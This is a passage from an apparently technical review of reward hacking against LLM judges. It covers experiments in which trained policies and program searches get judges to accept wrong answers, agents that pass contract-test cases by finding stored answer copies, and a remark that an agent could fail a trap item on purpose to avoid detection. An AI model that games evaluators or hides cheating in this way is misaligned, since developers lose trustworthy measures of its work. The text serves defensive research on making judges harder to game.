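If the three judges on the panel had made independent errors, they would have unanimously accepted about 47 per cent of the wrong answers after training, but the actual panel was barely stricter than Llama alone.

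Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted from 41 to 73 per cent. Qwen3-14B, which Zhou had kept out of training, accepted 56 per cent of wrong answers before training and 85 per cent after, so it did not detect the gaming either.

### Judges that answer first

Zhou argues that a judge shown an answer tends to rate how plausible it looks. Even when told to solve the problem itself and reject doubtful answers, the judge, Qwen3-4B, accepted 72 per cent of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer first and accept the candidate only if the two matched. It then accepted 1.2 per cent of wrong answers, even though it could still see the candidate.

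Under this rule, the judge can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. If it solves 93 per cent of the problems on its own, as Qwen3-4B did when it could reason, it can accept at most 7 per cent of wrong answers. Zhou also trained a policy with a judge that solved the problems without seeing the candidates. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

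Some of the improvement may come from letting the judge write more. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, the ordinary judge had 256 tokens for its verdict, while the judge that solved the problem first had 2,048 and could reason at length. The method also needs a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, answering first made the smallest judge easier to game and the larger ones harder to game.

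Gozel (2026) examined the judge prompts supplied with eight popular evaluation frameworks in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*. The method made sense for 24 of the prompts, but none of them used it. Nine had the judge reason step by step with the candidate already in view, an instruction similar to the one that failed in Zhou's experiment. All nine contained the same copied typing error, which showed that they came from one original prompt.

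Gozel then tested one of these frameworks on four small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, and the two best in each round became the starting point for the next. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured correctness but did not influence the search. Gozel counted a program as gaming the evaluation if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

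| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge answers first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping or touching intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Convert written durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the interval task, the winning program wrongly merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the one from 3 to 4. The ordinary judge found the line that caused this, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. When the judge wrote its own program first, that program was correct, and the gaming disappeared.

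On the duration task, the judge's own program wrongly accepted badly formed durations and passed only two thirds of the hidden tests. In one run, the search ended with programs that also passed two thirds, even though their average score was 0.99. In the other run, the final programs passed 96 per cent. Both runs with the ordinary judge had ended with fully correct programs. On the other two tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote correct programs from the start, so there was nothing to game.

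Gozel suggests a quick check before using the method, in which the judge attempts the task several times and its solutions are run on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 never solved the duration task in three attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task in all three attempts, and only 4 of 96 programs gamed it when it served as an ordinary judge.

But Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, and answering first still worked on that task. If its true success rate was one in three and it wrote a new program for each run, it would have got both programs right only about one time in nine. A developer should therefore also test the particular solution that the judge will use. The study covers few tasks and runs. Gozel is founding a company that assesses evaluators and declares this as a competing interest. The test programs and results are public.

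### Exact checks and hidden tests

If a program can check correctness exactly, a developer can use it instead of the judge for that part of the score. When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the correct result instead of for passing the judge, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's pass rate did not become inflated.

Exact checks still miss errors they do not test for. Every program in Gozel's interval task passed all the visible tests, because none of those tests included intervals that were close together without touching. The hidden tests found the mistake on the first random input. Hidden tests can have gaps too, so Gozel tried them on 16 deliberately broken programs, and they caught 15.

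Hidden tests stop being useful if a developer keeps submitting variants and choosing among them by hidden score, because the developer is then optimising for those tests too. Singh and colleagues argue that this has happened on leaderboards. Hiding the tests also does not stop an exploit that works on any question, such as the constant reply from Zheng and colleagues.

Wahi adds test items that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from a mistake in a set of 47 contract cases, where one answer key required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents that had found stored copies of the answers passed all 47 cases, including the faulty one. Without access to those copies, the same system scored 68.1 per cent. A perfect score on a set with such an item is now a reason to look for cheating, although an agent could avoid detection by failing that item on purpose.

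### Limits on movement and early stopping

Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the training reward to keep the policy close to the outputs on which they validated the judge. The penalty did not prevent gaming in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and a simple example shows why the right penalty is hard to find.

Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers are better than the rest, and the judge correctly gives them 2 extra points. Another 0.1 per cent contain an exploit that earns 8 extra points. The policy with the best trade-off again multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

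| Penalty, β | Better answers | Answers with the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 15% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 22% | 4% |
| 1 | 16% | 65% |

A strong penalty suppresses both the better answers and those containing the exploit, while a weak one lets the exploit dominate. The better answers peak at 26 per cent, when 19 per cent of answers contain the exploit.

Even a policy that stays close to the original model can game a judge. In one of Zhou's programming tests, a small model's judge picked the program it rated highest from 16 the model had written, which keeps the KL divergence from the original model to at most about 1.8. The true pass rate rose only from 27 to 29 per cent, while the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true rate grew from 20 to 59 points.

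Early stopping works if quality rises before it falls and somebody measures quality during training. A developer would need to check nearly 400 answers at each of two points in training to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 60 to 50 per cent. In Zhou's self-play experiment, accuracy never rose noticeably, so stopping early would have avoided the inflated scores but not produced a better policy.

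### Testing a judge before training on it

A developer should test the judge with its defences in place, since a defence such as length control can introduce weaknesses of its own. It makes sense to begin with the cheapest tests:

1. **Ordinary outputs.** Have people rate a few hundred outputs and measure their correlation with the judge's scores. Look separately at the best outputs, because training will produce more of these. If the judge answers first, test its own answers as well.
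2. **Degradations and manipulations.** Remove information from some outputs, and rewrite, pad or exaggerate others without adding any. Use enough texts to detect small changes in the score, and have people check that the rewritten versions are not really better.
3. **An adaptive search.** Have a program or a person look for outputs that score highly, using the judge's verdicts on earlier attempts. Then have people or exact checks assess the winners. A simple version is to generate 16 answers per question and compare the judge's favourites among 1, 4 and 16 of them. If the score rises with the number of candidates but quality does not, the judge is unsafe at that level of optimisation.
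4. **A short training run.** Train the intended policy by the intended method, then mix its answers with answers from before training. Have people rate them without knowing which are which, and give them enough time and expertise to find mistakes that the policy may have learned to hide.

The training run needs repeating, because gaming can depend on chance. Three of Zhou's five runs with the Gemma policy led to gaming. At that rate, the chance of seeing no gaming is 40 per cent with a single run and about 6 per cent with three.

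If any test finds an exploit, the developer should repair the judge and run a new search, since repeating the old one may show only that the known exploit no longer works. Even if people check 300 answers from the trained policy and find no gaming, up to about 1 per cent of its answers could still contain an exploit, and longer training could make that exploit common.
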